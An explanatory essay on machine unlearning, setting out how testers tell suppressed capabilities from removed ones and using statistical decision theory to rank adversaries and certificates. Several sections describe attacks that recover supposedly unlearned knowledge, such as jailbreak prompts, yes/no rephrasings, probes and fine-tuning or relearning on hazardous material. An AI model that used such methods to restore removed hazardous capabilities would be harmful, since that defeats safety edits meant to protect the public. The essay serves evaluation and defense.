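# Which adversaries should certify that an AI capability was removed and not just suppressed

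## Removal, suppression and the tests that tell them apart

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. People want this because European privacy law lets individuals demand that their data be erased, authors object to models that reproduce their books, and developers worry that a model that has learned virology or hacking techniques could help someone misuse them. But a model can stop showing a piece of knowledge without losing it.

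*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a model that was edited to lose facts about capital cities and could no longer answer a direct question about a country's capital. The researchers had a weaker model propose candidates (Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, for instance), asked the edited model about each one, "Is this the capital?", and compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No". The right answer ranked first. A single correct result could be luck, since the list is short and already contains the answer. But when the researchers ran a similar test on models edited by another method, the right answer ranked first for every fact they evaluated in the most deeply edited models.

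The edit stopped the model from giving the fact when asked directly, but not when asked a yes/no question. This is suppression, in which the model no longer shows a capability but some adversary can recover it from what the model still holds. Removal requires that the model hold no more of the capability than a model that never learned it. Failing both questions wouldn't establish removal, because a third format might still elicit the fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cannot state Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on.

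### What unlearning aims at

The forget set is the material a model should lose, and the retain set is the material it should keep. The forget set for a copyright complaint may be an exact list of a few novels, but for hazardous knowledge it can only be a sample. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used biology papers to represent dangerous biological knowledge and wanted the unlearning to extend to related facts outside the sample.

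The ideal result is easy to describe. Train a second model in the same way but without the forget set. This is the reference model, and the unlearned model should match it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put this as a minimisation. If $p^*$ is the reference model's distribution over outputs, then unlearning should find

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*),$$

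where $\mathcal{P}$ contains the output distributions that the chosen method can reach and $D$ is some measure of distance. The formula covers both halves of the job, because the reference model is ignorant of the forget set and competent at everything else. It also compares only outputs, and two models can agree on those while differing inside.

Researchers rarely have the reference model, because the point of unlearning is to avoid a second training run. They use substitutes instead. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), a study of models that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books, used a separate model that had not been pretrained on the books.

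The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark built by Li and colleagues, is commonly used to measure hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote them to cover the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and removed sensitive material before release. Each question has four options, labelled A to D, and the tester counts the one with the highest logit as the model's answer. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one.

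Random guessing scores 25%, so a model near that figure shows no sign of the knowledge in this format. A model that scores far below 25% must retain some information about the right answers, since it misses them more often than chance would. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That inference seems fair for a model nobody has tampered with, but it is weaker for one that someone has edited to lower the score.

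Gradient ascent is one of two unlearning methods that recur in the experiments. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the forget set less probable instead of more probable. Ren and colleagues note that it is sensitive to its settings and can badly damage the rest of the model, so researchers often add a second term to the objective to preserve performance on the retain set.

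The other method is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a text. At one chosen layer, RMU pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector, large enough that later layers struggle to process the result, and it penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text. Writing $M(t)$ for the edited model's activations on token $t$, $M_0(t)$ for the original's and $c\,\mathbf{u}$ for the scaled random vector, the method minimises

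$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|M(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|M(t) - M_0(t)\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain set gets.

RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell by one percentage point. But RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues themselves say that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Ren and colleagues classify RMU as a method designed only for suppression and gradient ascent as one designed for removal. They add that methods designed for removal may in practice only suppress.

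### Four adversaries

In this literature, an adversary is a tester with defined limits on what they may see, change and spend. The tester may well be a friendly evaluator standing in for an attacker.

The most limited adversary can only send prompts and read the model's text output, and sometimes its logits. A paying customer of a commercial model is in this position. Such a tester can still rephrase the question, translate it, sample the same answer many times, or ask something that depends on the missing fact, and the Ottawa test needed nothing more. Li and colleagues had this adversary in mind for RMU. They set retraining attacks aside, arguing that a company serving a closed model can always apply unlearning as the last step before deployment.

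A developer or an outside auditor may also see the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small predictor trained to predict a label from them. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct option from the activations on half of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, then tested them on the other half, layer by layer. Such tests leave the weights unchanged, though some testers also alter the activations while the model runs.

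Anyone who holds the weights can do all this and also train the model further. The fine-tuning adversary uses training data that do not contain the tested answers, so any answers that come back must already have been in the model. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger (2024) describes a test of this kind that he developed with Aghyad Deeb. The tester takes a set of facts that should all be gone, trains the model on some of them, and checks whether accuracy rises on the others. The facts must be independent, because if they helped to predict each other, accuracy could rise even if they had been removed. One of their datasets therefore pairs invented names with random years of birth, so that learning one person's birth year does not help the model guess another's.

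*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) draws on earlier studies to suggest why retraining a model on some birth years brings back others. Unlearning by fine-tuning may disable a retrieval pathway that many facts share without erasing the facts, so retraining on a few of them would reopen the pathway for the rest.

The relearning adversary trains on the target material itself and measures how hard the capability is to recover. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the two weight-changing attacks, using 10 examples from the forget set in one and 1,000 from the retain set in the other. With enough target material, relearning usually succeeds eventually, since even the reference model can learn from a textbook. The interesting result is therefore the amount of data, training steps, compute and tuning that recovery takes. The limit on how much of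 these the tester may use is called the recovery budget. Researchers call a model tamper-resistant when recovery takes a large amount of these resources. *DETER* (2026) treats tamper resistance as a particular problem for open-weight models, since users can fine-tune them on any data.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Someone checking whether this worked could be asking any of three questions.

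*Can the unlearned model be told apart from the reference model?* This test applies the formal definition literally, so any difference counts, even one that reveals nothing about the removed knowledge. When Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would break an RMU-edited model, the model produced gibberish. A model that had never read any virology would presumably guess instead, giving fluent but wrong answers. A tester could easily tell the two apart, even if the gibberish contained no facts about viruses.

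*Does the model still carry information about a particular fact?* For example, does anything in the model favour Ottawa over Toronto as the capital of Canada? *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $Z$ the model's internal representation of the question. Removal is complete for that representation if the mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is zero, which means that no decoder can predict $Y$ from $Z$ better than it could from the overall frequencies of the answers. The failure of one probe does not establish this, because a different decoder might succeed.

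Requiring that no trace of the capability remain may also be too strict. A reference model that was never trained on the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital might still favour Ottawa as the answer because it has read that Parliament sits there. The definition of removal therefore compares the model with one that never learned the capability.

*How much retraining does it take to restore the capability?* Rosati and colleagues measure this as a hitting time $\tau$, the number of training updates before the model's error on the attacker's data falls to a set threshold. For a single fact, this number is not very informative, because one sentence can teach either model about Ottawa. For a whole field such as virology, it could matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to publish the weights, because some people who would retrain a model for an afternoon would not take on a project of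 several months.

If the weights of the unlearned model were statistically indistinguishable from those of the reference model, every test would give the same result on both, and all three questions would have the same answer. Otherwise, the three questions can have different answers. Rosati and colleagues constructed a model whose representation holds no information about the correct answers but which relearns them in one training step. They also slowed relearning in a model that had lost nothing, by rescaling its weights without changing its outputs.

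### What a failed attack is worth

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its protections against misuse. If the company's own testers can use a model to cause harm, or a proxy for harm, the protections need strengthening. If the testers fail, the company learns less, because a bad actor may put in much more effort. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

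A claim of removal covers every attack that someone might try, so one genuine success refutes it, while a failure rules out only the attack that was tried. An attack can also fail because the prompt was badly worded or the probe was too simple. Roger mentions a technique for resisting fine-tuning that failed once the attacker chose a better learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. Li and colleagues found that their probes did only slightly better than chance on RMU models, and took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But the probes were linear, meaning that they could only take weighted sums of the activations, so the result doesn't cover other decoders.

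In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books. They released it so that other people could attack it, because they thought adversarial attempts were the best way to assess unlearning. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested that model and found that it answered trivia questions about the books roughly as well as the original model.

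Successful attacks need checking too, because an attack can teach the model the answer. Lynch and colleagues also trained the model on 8,000 sentences from the books, which brought it close to the original on a measure of familiarity with the stories. Some of that gain may be new learning. The natural control is to run the same attack on a reference model and count only the gain beyond what the reference model shows.

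Repeated failures by capable testers do add up to something, but mostly with regard to attacks like the ones they tried. A certificate therefore has to name its adversary class: it is a stated guarantee that holds for every adversary in that class. A test that can only reject a model is a screen, however many models it catches. For recovery time, Rosati and colleagues write the requirement as

$$B \le \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau(A),$$

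where $B$ is the number of updates that the certificate guarantees and $\mathfrak{A}$ is the family of attacks. The guarantee can be no better than the fastest attack in the family, and adding attacks to the family can only lower it.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reserves the term "true forgetting" for a defence that holds against all adversary classes, including those with full access to the weights. Unless the adversary's resources are limited, probably no useful model can meet this standard, since someone with the weights and a textbook can teach the model the subject again.

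The same model can pass or fail depending on which class of adversary is tested. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a test model edited to suppress a secret. Fifty steps of training on other material did not restore the secret, but one step of training on the secret itself did. A probe could read the secret from the edited model throughout. A certificate covering only fifty steps of training on other material might have been accurate, but it would not have helped anyone worried about an adversary who could train on the secret.

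*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) claims only "increased resistance to recovery", not deletion. Its unlearning method was tested against stronger versions of two attacks, one that steers the model's activations and one that briefly retrains it on the target domain. The method generally slowed recovery, but neither attack failed outright.

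## How statisticians rank tests by what they can reveal

A tester who has a model's weights can run the model and read its answers, so they can learn at least as much as a tester who sees only the answers. Other comparisons are less obvious, such as whether fine-tuning reveals more than a probe, or how much a tester loses by seeing only the logits. Between about 1949 and 1964, statisticians developed a general theory of such comparisons, mostly to help people choose between ways of collecting data.

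### Experiments and garblings

In this theory, an experiment is a family of probability distributions, one for each possible state of the world. The tester doesn't know the state and has to make a decision from one observation drawn from the matching distribution. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, gives the example of a physicist who wants to know the half-life of carbon-14. The physicist could count the atoms that decay in two hours, or wait until a million atoms have decayed and note the time. Both plans provide information about the half-life, but one produces a count and the other a duration, and it isn't obvious which is more informative.

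In symbols, an experiment is $\mathcal{E} = (P_\theta : \theta \in \Theta)$, where $\Theta$ is the set of possible states and $P_\theta$ is the distribution of the observation when the state is $\theta$. The observation can be anything, including a paragraph of text or a full set of model weights.

A garbling is a way of processing an observation, possibly at random, without using the unknown state $\theta$. Rounding a measurement is a garbling, and so is adding noise or throwing away half the data. Formally, a garbling is a Markov kernel $K$, a rule that gives each possible observation its own probability distribution over new observations. $P_\theta K$ denotes the distribution that results when an observation from $P_\theta$ goes through $K$. The rule $K$ must not depend on $\theta$, because someone who already knew the half-life could turn an observation containing no information into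 a perfect measurement of it.

An experiment $\mathcal{E}$ is Blackwell sufficient for another experiment $\mathcal{F} = (Q_\theta : \theta \in \Theta)$ if a single garbling turns one into the other in every state:

$$P_\theta K = Q_\theta \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

The name comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who connected garbling with decisions. Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues (2018), in *Unique Informations and Deficiencies*, describe a decision problem by the probabilities of the states before any observation, a set of actions, and a loss for each action in each state. The tester picks a rule for turning observations into actions, and the rule's expected loss is its risk. By Blackwell's theorem, $\mathcal{E}$ allows a risk at least as low as $\mathcal{F}$ does in every decision problem exactly when $\mathcal{F}$ is a garbling of $\mathcal{E}$.

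If $\mathcal{F}$ is a garbling of $\mathcal{E}$, a tester with $\mathcal{E}$ can garble the observation and then apply whatever rule works best for $\mathcal{F}$, so $\mathcal{E}$ can't be worse. More surprisingly, if no such garbling exists, $\mathcal{F}$ does strictly better in some decision problem. Checking whether $\mathcal{F}$ is a garbling of $\mathcal{E}$ therefore determines whether $\mathcal{E}$ is at least as good for every use of the data, including uses that nobody has thought of. This is attractive for a certificate because a developer can't list everything an adversary might want to do with leaked knowledge.

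Most pairs of experiments are incomparable, which means neither is a garbling of the other. For example, a test that reveals only what a model knows about chemistry can't be ranked against one that reveals only what it knows about biology. *Computationally efficient reductions between some statistical models* (Lou, Bresler and Pananjady, 2024) reports that statisticians know fewer than five families of explicit procedures that convert one experiment exactly into another.

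### Le Cam deficiency

Lucien Le Cam got around this by asking how close a garbling can come when an exact one doesn't exist. His measure uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The deficiency of $\mathcal{E}$ with respect to $\mathcal{F}$ is

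$$\delta(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}) = \inf_K \, \sup_{\theta \in \Theta} \, \| P_\theta K - Q_\theta \|_{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

For each garbling $K$, the formula takes the error of its imitation of $\mathcal{F}$ in the state where that error is largest. The formula's value is the smallest of these worst-case errors over all choices of $K$.

The deficiency $\delta(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F})$ measures how far $\mathcal{E}$ falls short of simulating $\mathcal{F}$, and it is zero when $\mathcal{E}$ is Blackwell sufficient for $\mathcal{F}$. Swapping the arguments can give a very different value. For example, a full set of medical records can simulate its own one-page summary perfectly, but the summary may simulate the records very poorly. The larger of the two deficiencies is called the Le Cam distance.

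Deficiency has a direct meaning for decisions. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and $\delta(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}) \le \varepsilon$. Then for every rule $\rho_{\mathcal{F}}$ that a tester could use with $\mathcal{F}$, there is a rule $\rho_{\mathcal{E}}$ for $\mathcal{E}$ with

$$R_\theta(\mathcal{E}, \rho_{\mathcal{E}}) \le R_\theta(\mathcal{F}, \rho_{\mathcal{F}}) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

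where $R_\theta$ is the risk when the state is $\theta$. The tester runs the best garbling and then applies $\rho_{\mathcal{F}}$. Le Cam proved the converse too, so the deficiency is the smallest penalty that covers every state and every such loss.

In unlearning, the natural quantity to calculate is how far the reference model, which never learned the material, falls short of simulating the unlearned model. This is an upper bound on what an adversary could gain, in any decision, from having the unlearned model instead of the reference model, so if it is zero, the adversary gains nothing.

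A good result on one task doesn't limit how large the deficiency can be. *Approximate Computation via Decision-Theoretic Simulability* (Akdemir, 2026) describes a world with two yes/no facts and a summary that keeps one and drops the other. People who care only about the fact in the summary lose nothing. But the summary's deficiency relative to the full observation is 1/2, because the best anyone can do for the missing fact is toss a coin, which has a maximum error of 1/2. An audit that relies on a single benchmark can miss a large deficiency in the same way.

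Calculating a deficiency is usually hard. Akdemir notes that if the states and observations are few enough to list in tables, it becomes a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Nobody could write out such a table for the weights of a language model, so the theory is more useful for reasoning about which tests can replace which others than for calculating a deficiency for a real model.

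### Two hypotheses and the trade-off function

Things get simpler when the world has only two possible states. A tester might have to decide whether a score came from the reference model, with distribution $P$, or from an unlearned model that kept something, with distribution $Q$. Two errors are possible. A false alarm means accusing the reference model, and a miss means clearing the model that kept something. For a rule $\phi$, write $\alpha_\phi$ for the false alarm rate and $\beta_\phi$ for the miss rate. The trade-off function is the lowest possible miss rate at each permitted false alarm rate:

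$$T(P, Q)(\alpha) = \inf_\phi \{ \beta_\phi : \alpha_\phi \le \alpha \}.$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, no test does better than raising the alarm at random a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. The miss rate is then $1 - \alpha$, so the trade-off function is a straight line. The further the trade-off function drops below that line, the easier the two distributions are to tell apart. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is to raise the alarm when the observation is sufficiently more probable under $Q$ than under $P$.

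Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, built a definition of privacy on these curves. Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised algorithm can depend on any one person's record. Their version, $f$-differential privacy or $f$-DP, requires an algorithm $M$ to satisfy

$$T(M(S), M(S')) \ge f$$

for every pair of datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record. Here $f$ is a whole curve, chosen in advance, and no test of whether a particular person's record is in the data can do better than the curve allows. Certified unlearning makes a similar comparison, with a retrained model on one side.

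The older and more common definition uses two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ (this $\delta$ is unrelated to deficiency). It requires the probability of any output event on $S$ to be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its probability on $S'$, plus $\delta$. Dong and colleagues include it as a special case whose curve is made of straight pieces. The curve starts at a miss rate of $1 - \delta$ when no false alarms are allowed, falls steeply with slope $-e^{\varepsilon}$, and then falls more gently with slope $-e^{-\varepsilon}$ until it reaches zero. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0, it is the straight line for two identical distributions.

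The most convenient curves come from a pair of bell curves. Let $G_\mu$ be the trade-off function between a normal distribution with mean 0 and one with mean $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. Then

$$G_\mu(\alpha) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \mu),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The inner term $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the cutoff above which the tester raises the alarm, and the formula gives the chance that a score centred on $\mu$ lands below it. Dong and colleagues regard $\mu = 0.5$ as reasonably private, $\mu = 1$ as borderline and $\mu = 3$ as basically not private, since a tester can then hold both error rates to about 7%.

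Suppose that a model's score on one question has mean 0 if it is the reference model and mean 1 if it kept the material. With false alarms limited to 5%, the cutoff is about 1.645, and the miss rate is $\Phi(0.645)$, or about 74%. The test is nearly useless. Now suppose the tester has nine independent scores of the same kind. Averaging them leaves the difference in means at 1 but cuts the standard deviation to a third, so the models are now three standard deviations apart. The miss rate falls to $\Phi(-1.355)$, or about 9%. In general, independent observations with parameters $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ act together like one observation with

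$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \cdots + \mu_n^2}.$$

A trace that is invisible on one question can be obvious across a forget set, but the improvement depends on how independent the scores are. If the tester copied one score nine times, $\mu$ would stay at 1. Nine paraphrases of a single question would probably give a value between that and the value for nine independent questions.

By Blackwell's theorem for two hypotheses, the trade-off curve $T(P, Q)$ lies on or below $T(P', Q')$ everywhere exactly when some garbling turns $P$ into $P'$ and $Q$ into $Q'$. Comparing the curves is enough because, with only two hypotheses, everything a tester has learned comes down to one number, the updated probability of $Q$. Every decision problem can then be broken down into yes/no decisions that compare this number with a threshold, and the trade-off curve gives the best possible performance on all of them.

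Su (2024) concludes from this, in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, that any measure of the difference between two distributions that never rises when someone processes the data must be a function of the trade-off curve. Such a measure can lose information, so the curve can't always be recovered from it. Privacy researchers often use the Rényi divergences, an infinite family of such measures. Su gives two pairs of distributions where every Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large for the first pair as for the second, but total variation is larger for the second. Comparing all of these divergences can therefore mislead researchers about which pair is easier to distinguish in some test.

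Trade-off functions are not enough to compare tests when there are three possible answers. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the capital of Canada is Ottawa, Toronto or Vancouver, and initially thinks each is equally likely. One test, Reveal, prints the right city with probability 2/3 and otherwise prints nothing. Another, Check, picks one of the three cities at random and truthfully reports whether it is the capital. If the choice is between just two of the cities, say Ottawa and Toronto, Reveal settles it with probability 2/3. Check settles it whenever it picks either of those two, which also happens with probability 2/3, but picking Vancouver doesn't help distinguish them. The two tests therefore have the same trade-off functions for every pair of cities.

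The tests are not equivalent, however. A tester who must name the capital succeeds 7/9 of the time with Reveal and only 2/3 of the time with Check. A tester who must name a city that is *not* the capital always succeeds with Check, but fails 1/9 of the time with Reveal. Neither test is a garbling of the other, and each falls short of simulating the other by at least 1/9. As Akdemir explains, comparing pairs allows a different garbling for each pair, while a general guarantee needs one garbling that works for every state. Deficiency requires a single garbling, so it is the right tool for larger families.

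### Ranking access to a model

Applying this to a model requires defining the unknown state. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948, but one can imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the training data reflected that. Training is random, so each world produces a distribution over possible weights, and these two distributions form an experiment. Deeb and Roger say that unlearning has fully removed the fact if the resulting weights have zero mutual information with the answer, which means the two distributions are the same after unlearning.

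Suppose adversaries can all use the same prompts but observe different things about the model. Text is a garbling of logits, because the model samples tokens according to the logits, and the randomness in the sampling doesn't depend on when the WHO was founded. Logits are a garbling of activations, and activations are a garbling of weights, because anyone with the weights can run the model and record its activations and logits. By Blackwell's theorem, the best tester with the weights does at least as well as the best tester with the activations, and so on down to text, whatever the testers are trying to find out.

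The step from activations to logits works if the tester sees the activations at every layer, including the logits. A tester who sees only one middle layer might know less than a customer who sees the logits, because the later layers could add the founding date from their own weights. Turning the middle layer's activations into logits would then require weights that depend on the unknown fact, so it would not be a garbling.

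Fine-tuning fits the same scheme. If the new training data don't depend on the fact, fine-tuning is only a way of processing the weights, so it can't create information about the fact, though it can make existing information much easier to read. If a model refuses to give a date before such fine-tuning and afterwards gives the right one more reliably than chance, it must already have contained the date. Deeb and Roger's test applies this logic by training a model on some forgotten facts and then looking for others that are independent of them.

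In principle, training a model on one fact can help reveal another even when the two are independent. Imagine two coin tosses, and weights that record only whether they matched. Neither the weights nor the second toss alone reveals how the first coin landed, but a tester who trains the model on the second result could work out the first. Banerjee and colleagues use this as their example of purely synergistic information, which appears only when someone combines two sources. Language models probably don't store founding dates like this, but strictly, fine-tuning is limited to revealing what the weights and the new training data contain *together*. Deeb and Roger partly account for this by requiring that nobody could guess a tested fact from the other facts and the rest of the original training data.

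Blackwell's theorem does not cover training on the fact itself. If the attacker trains on "1948" in one world and "1949" in the other, the processing depends on the unknown state, so it is not a garbling. A successful relearning attack therefore needs a comparison with the reference model to show that the fact was already in the model. An attack that succeeds with properly independent data shows this without the comparison.

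The theory also leaves some attacks unranked. An attacker with the weights could fine-tune the model and read its answers, or fit a probe to the original model's activations. Neither attack has to be a garbling of the other, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

A small example shows how much the type of access can matter. Suppose the best reading of a yes/no fact from the weights is wrong with probability 0.1, the reading from the logits is wrong with probability 0.4, and the reading from the reference model is wrong half the time, which makes it worthless. The logit reading arises from the weight reading by an extra random flip with probability 0.375. Two flips with probabilities $a$ and $b$ combine into one with probability $a + b - 2ab$, and here

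$$0.1 + 0.375 - 2(0.1)(0.375) = 0.4.$$

The logits are therefore a garbling of the weights, and the weights can simulate them without error.

The reference model can't do as well because it contains no information about the fact. Its best imitation of either reading is to output "yes" half the time, whatever the truth is. The logits give "yes" with probability 0.6 when the answer is yes and 0.4 when it is no, so the imitation is off by 0.1 in each case. The weights give "yes" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the imitation is off by 0.4. The table gives the deficiencies in all directions.

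| What the tester has | Shortfall in simulating the reference model | Shortfall in simulating the logits | Shortfall in simulating the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logits | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Reference model | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A test of the logits reveals a quarter of the gap between the unlearned model and the reference model. If a developer used it to certify that nobody could gain more than 0.1 from having the unlearned model, that limit would be correct for a customer who sees only this logit reading, but too low by a factor of four for anyone who could download the weights. Repeating the prompt wouldn't help the customer because the model would return the same logits, whereas each score in the Gaussian example added new evidence.

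New questions could help, especially if the customer chooses each one based on the earlier answers. Akdemir gives a bound for such conversations. If two models' answers at step $i$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_i$ in total variation, whatever the conversation so far, then their complete transcripts differ by at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_i$. A difference of 0.01 per answer could grow to as much as 0.3 over thirty questions. The condition has to hold for every possible history, including strange ones, so measuring the average difference over ordinary conversations would not be enough.

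In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) apply Blackwell sufficiency to audits of real language models. They compare a model's internal representations before and after unlearning to measure how much information both contain about whether a text belonged to the forget set. They say that after successful unlearning, neither representation should be Blackwell sufficient for the other. This condition seems too strong. If the new representation contained no information about membership in the forget set, anyone could simulate it by drawing from a fixed distribution, so the old representation would be sufficient for it. Successful removal should only make it impossible to simulate the old representation from the new one.

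### What changes when computation is limited

All these results unrealistically allow the tester to use any garbling, however long it takes to compute. Suppose someone stored the WHO's founding date in the weights, encrypted with a cipher that an adversary could break only by trying keys for billions of years. In Blackwell's theory the weights reveal the date perfectly, even though nobody with a real computer could learn more about the date from them than from the reference model's weights.

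Lou and colleagues construct two experiments that differ in this way. Both hide a set of $k$ positions among $d$. In one, the tester sees a list of $d$ noisy numbers, with $\sqrt{k}$ added at each hidden position. In the other, the tester sees a noisy grid with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, with 1 added wherever the row and the column both belong to the hidden set. When $k$ is much larger than $4 \log d$ and much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$, as they choose it to be, the hidden set can almost always be identified from the data in either experiment. A tester with unlimited time can then turn either experiment into the other by finding the set and adding fresh noise, so the Le Cam distance between them is close to zero.

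The two require very different amounts of computation, though. To find the hidden set in the list, the tester picks the $k$ largest numbers. In the grid, the tester can find it by comparing every possible set of $k$ positions, which soon becomes infeasible as $d$ grows. Lou and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can convert the grid into the list if the planted clique conjecture is true. The conjecture is, roughly, that no efficient algorithm can find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. The grid has $d$ times as many numbers as the list and contains practically the same information, but it is much less useful to a tester with realistic computing power.

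One way to deal with this is to restrict the permitted garblings. Akdemir fixes a time budget $p$ and allows only the class $\mathcal{K}_p$ of programs that stay within it. This gives a computational deficiency,

$$\delta_p(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}) = \inf_{K \in \mathcal{K}_p} \, \sup_{\theta \in \Theta} \, \| P_\theta K - Q_\theta \|_{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

When a compute budget limits which garblings are allowed, the deficiency is never smaller than the ordinary deficiency, and increasing the budget never raises it. If an efficient garbling of $\mathcal{E}$ approximates $\mathcal{F}$ with small error, then any efficient test designed for $\mathcal{F}$ also works with $\mathcal{E}$, with a small increase in risk. Usable information is a related idea that counts only what a limited decoder can extract from an observation.

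Akdemir also warns about claims that cover problems of every size. If the program may change with the size of the problem, it can contain a table of answers for each size, so its speed is evidence of very little. A useful guarantee specifies one program, its running time and its error. The programs that turn weights into activations, logits and text easily meet this standard because they only run the model. A tester who has the weights and enough computing power to run the model can therefore still do everything that a paying customer can.

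But this ranking doesn't carry over to particular tests. A linear probe can't reproduce how the rest of the network responds to a cleverly worded prompt. Deeb and Roger point out that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, can still extract knowledge from RMU-edited models on which probes do badly. An auditor who relied on those probes could have passed a model that someone with much less access could break with prompts alone.

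## The view that a certificate must cover every test

An auditor who certifies a model after a fixed set of attacks assumes that nobody will come up with a better one. So far, that assumption has been unreliable. Eldan and Russinovich's model seemed to have lost its knowledge of Harry Potter until other researchers tested it with trivia questions. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, cites research in which a model passed one check and failed another. It also warns that companies could publish only the results that make them look good.

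A certificate can cover every attack without listing them if it shows that the unlearned model and the reference model, retrained without the forget set, come from nearly identical distributions over weights. Prompting, probing, fine-tuning and anything else an attacker can do with the weights are all ways of processing them, and processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. So no attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, can work much better on the unlearned model than on the reference model.

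A certificate that covers every test guarantees more from a single condition than any other kind, and it even covers relearning. Relearning is a garbling here because the unknown is only which of two models the attacker holds, and the attacker can train either one on the same textbook without knowing which it is. It would not be a garbling if the unknown were the fact itself. So if the reference model rarely relearns virology within a thousand steps, the unlearned model rarely does either.

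### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, made the condition precise. Their $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified removal requires

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in \mathcal{T}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained} \in \mathcal{T}] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models swapped, for every set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible models, every dataset and every removed record. These are the inequalities of differential privacy, but they compare unlearning with retraining, so the original training doesn't have to be private. If some attack succeeds on 1% of retrained models and $\varepsilon = 1$, it can succeed on at most 2.7% of unlearned models, plus $\delta$.

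Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training record affects only its own weight. If the model is retrained without a record, that record's weight is exactly zero. An approximate method might leave it at 0.001, which is enough to show that the record was in the data.

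Their method hides such traces with noise. It applies to linear models with a regularisation penalty and a convex loss, which means that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. During training, the developer adds a random linear term to the loss, which tilts the bowl in a random direction. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer takes one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the lowest point would be without the record:

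$$\mathbf{w}^- = \mathbf{w}^* + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}^*$ is the original weights, $\Delta$ is the deleted record's contribution to the slope, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data.

The estimate is slightly off, and the direction of the error could reveal the record. If $r$ is an upper bound on the slope that remains at the new weights, the random tilt hides that slope when its standard deviation in each direction is $cr/\varepsilon$, with $\delta = 1.5e^{-c^2/2}$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the standard deviation has to be about $4.4r$. The errors add up over successive deletions, and the developer has to retrain once they exceed what the tilt can hide.

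This worked well on a task of classifying photographs by scene. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but in exchange the model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, and each deletion took less than 1/250 of the computation needed to retrain. However, the linear model sat on top of a large network that other people had trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate covered only the linear part. A language model presumably holds most of its knowledge in the layers this method does not change.

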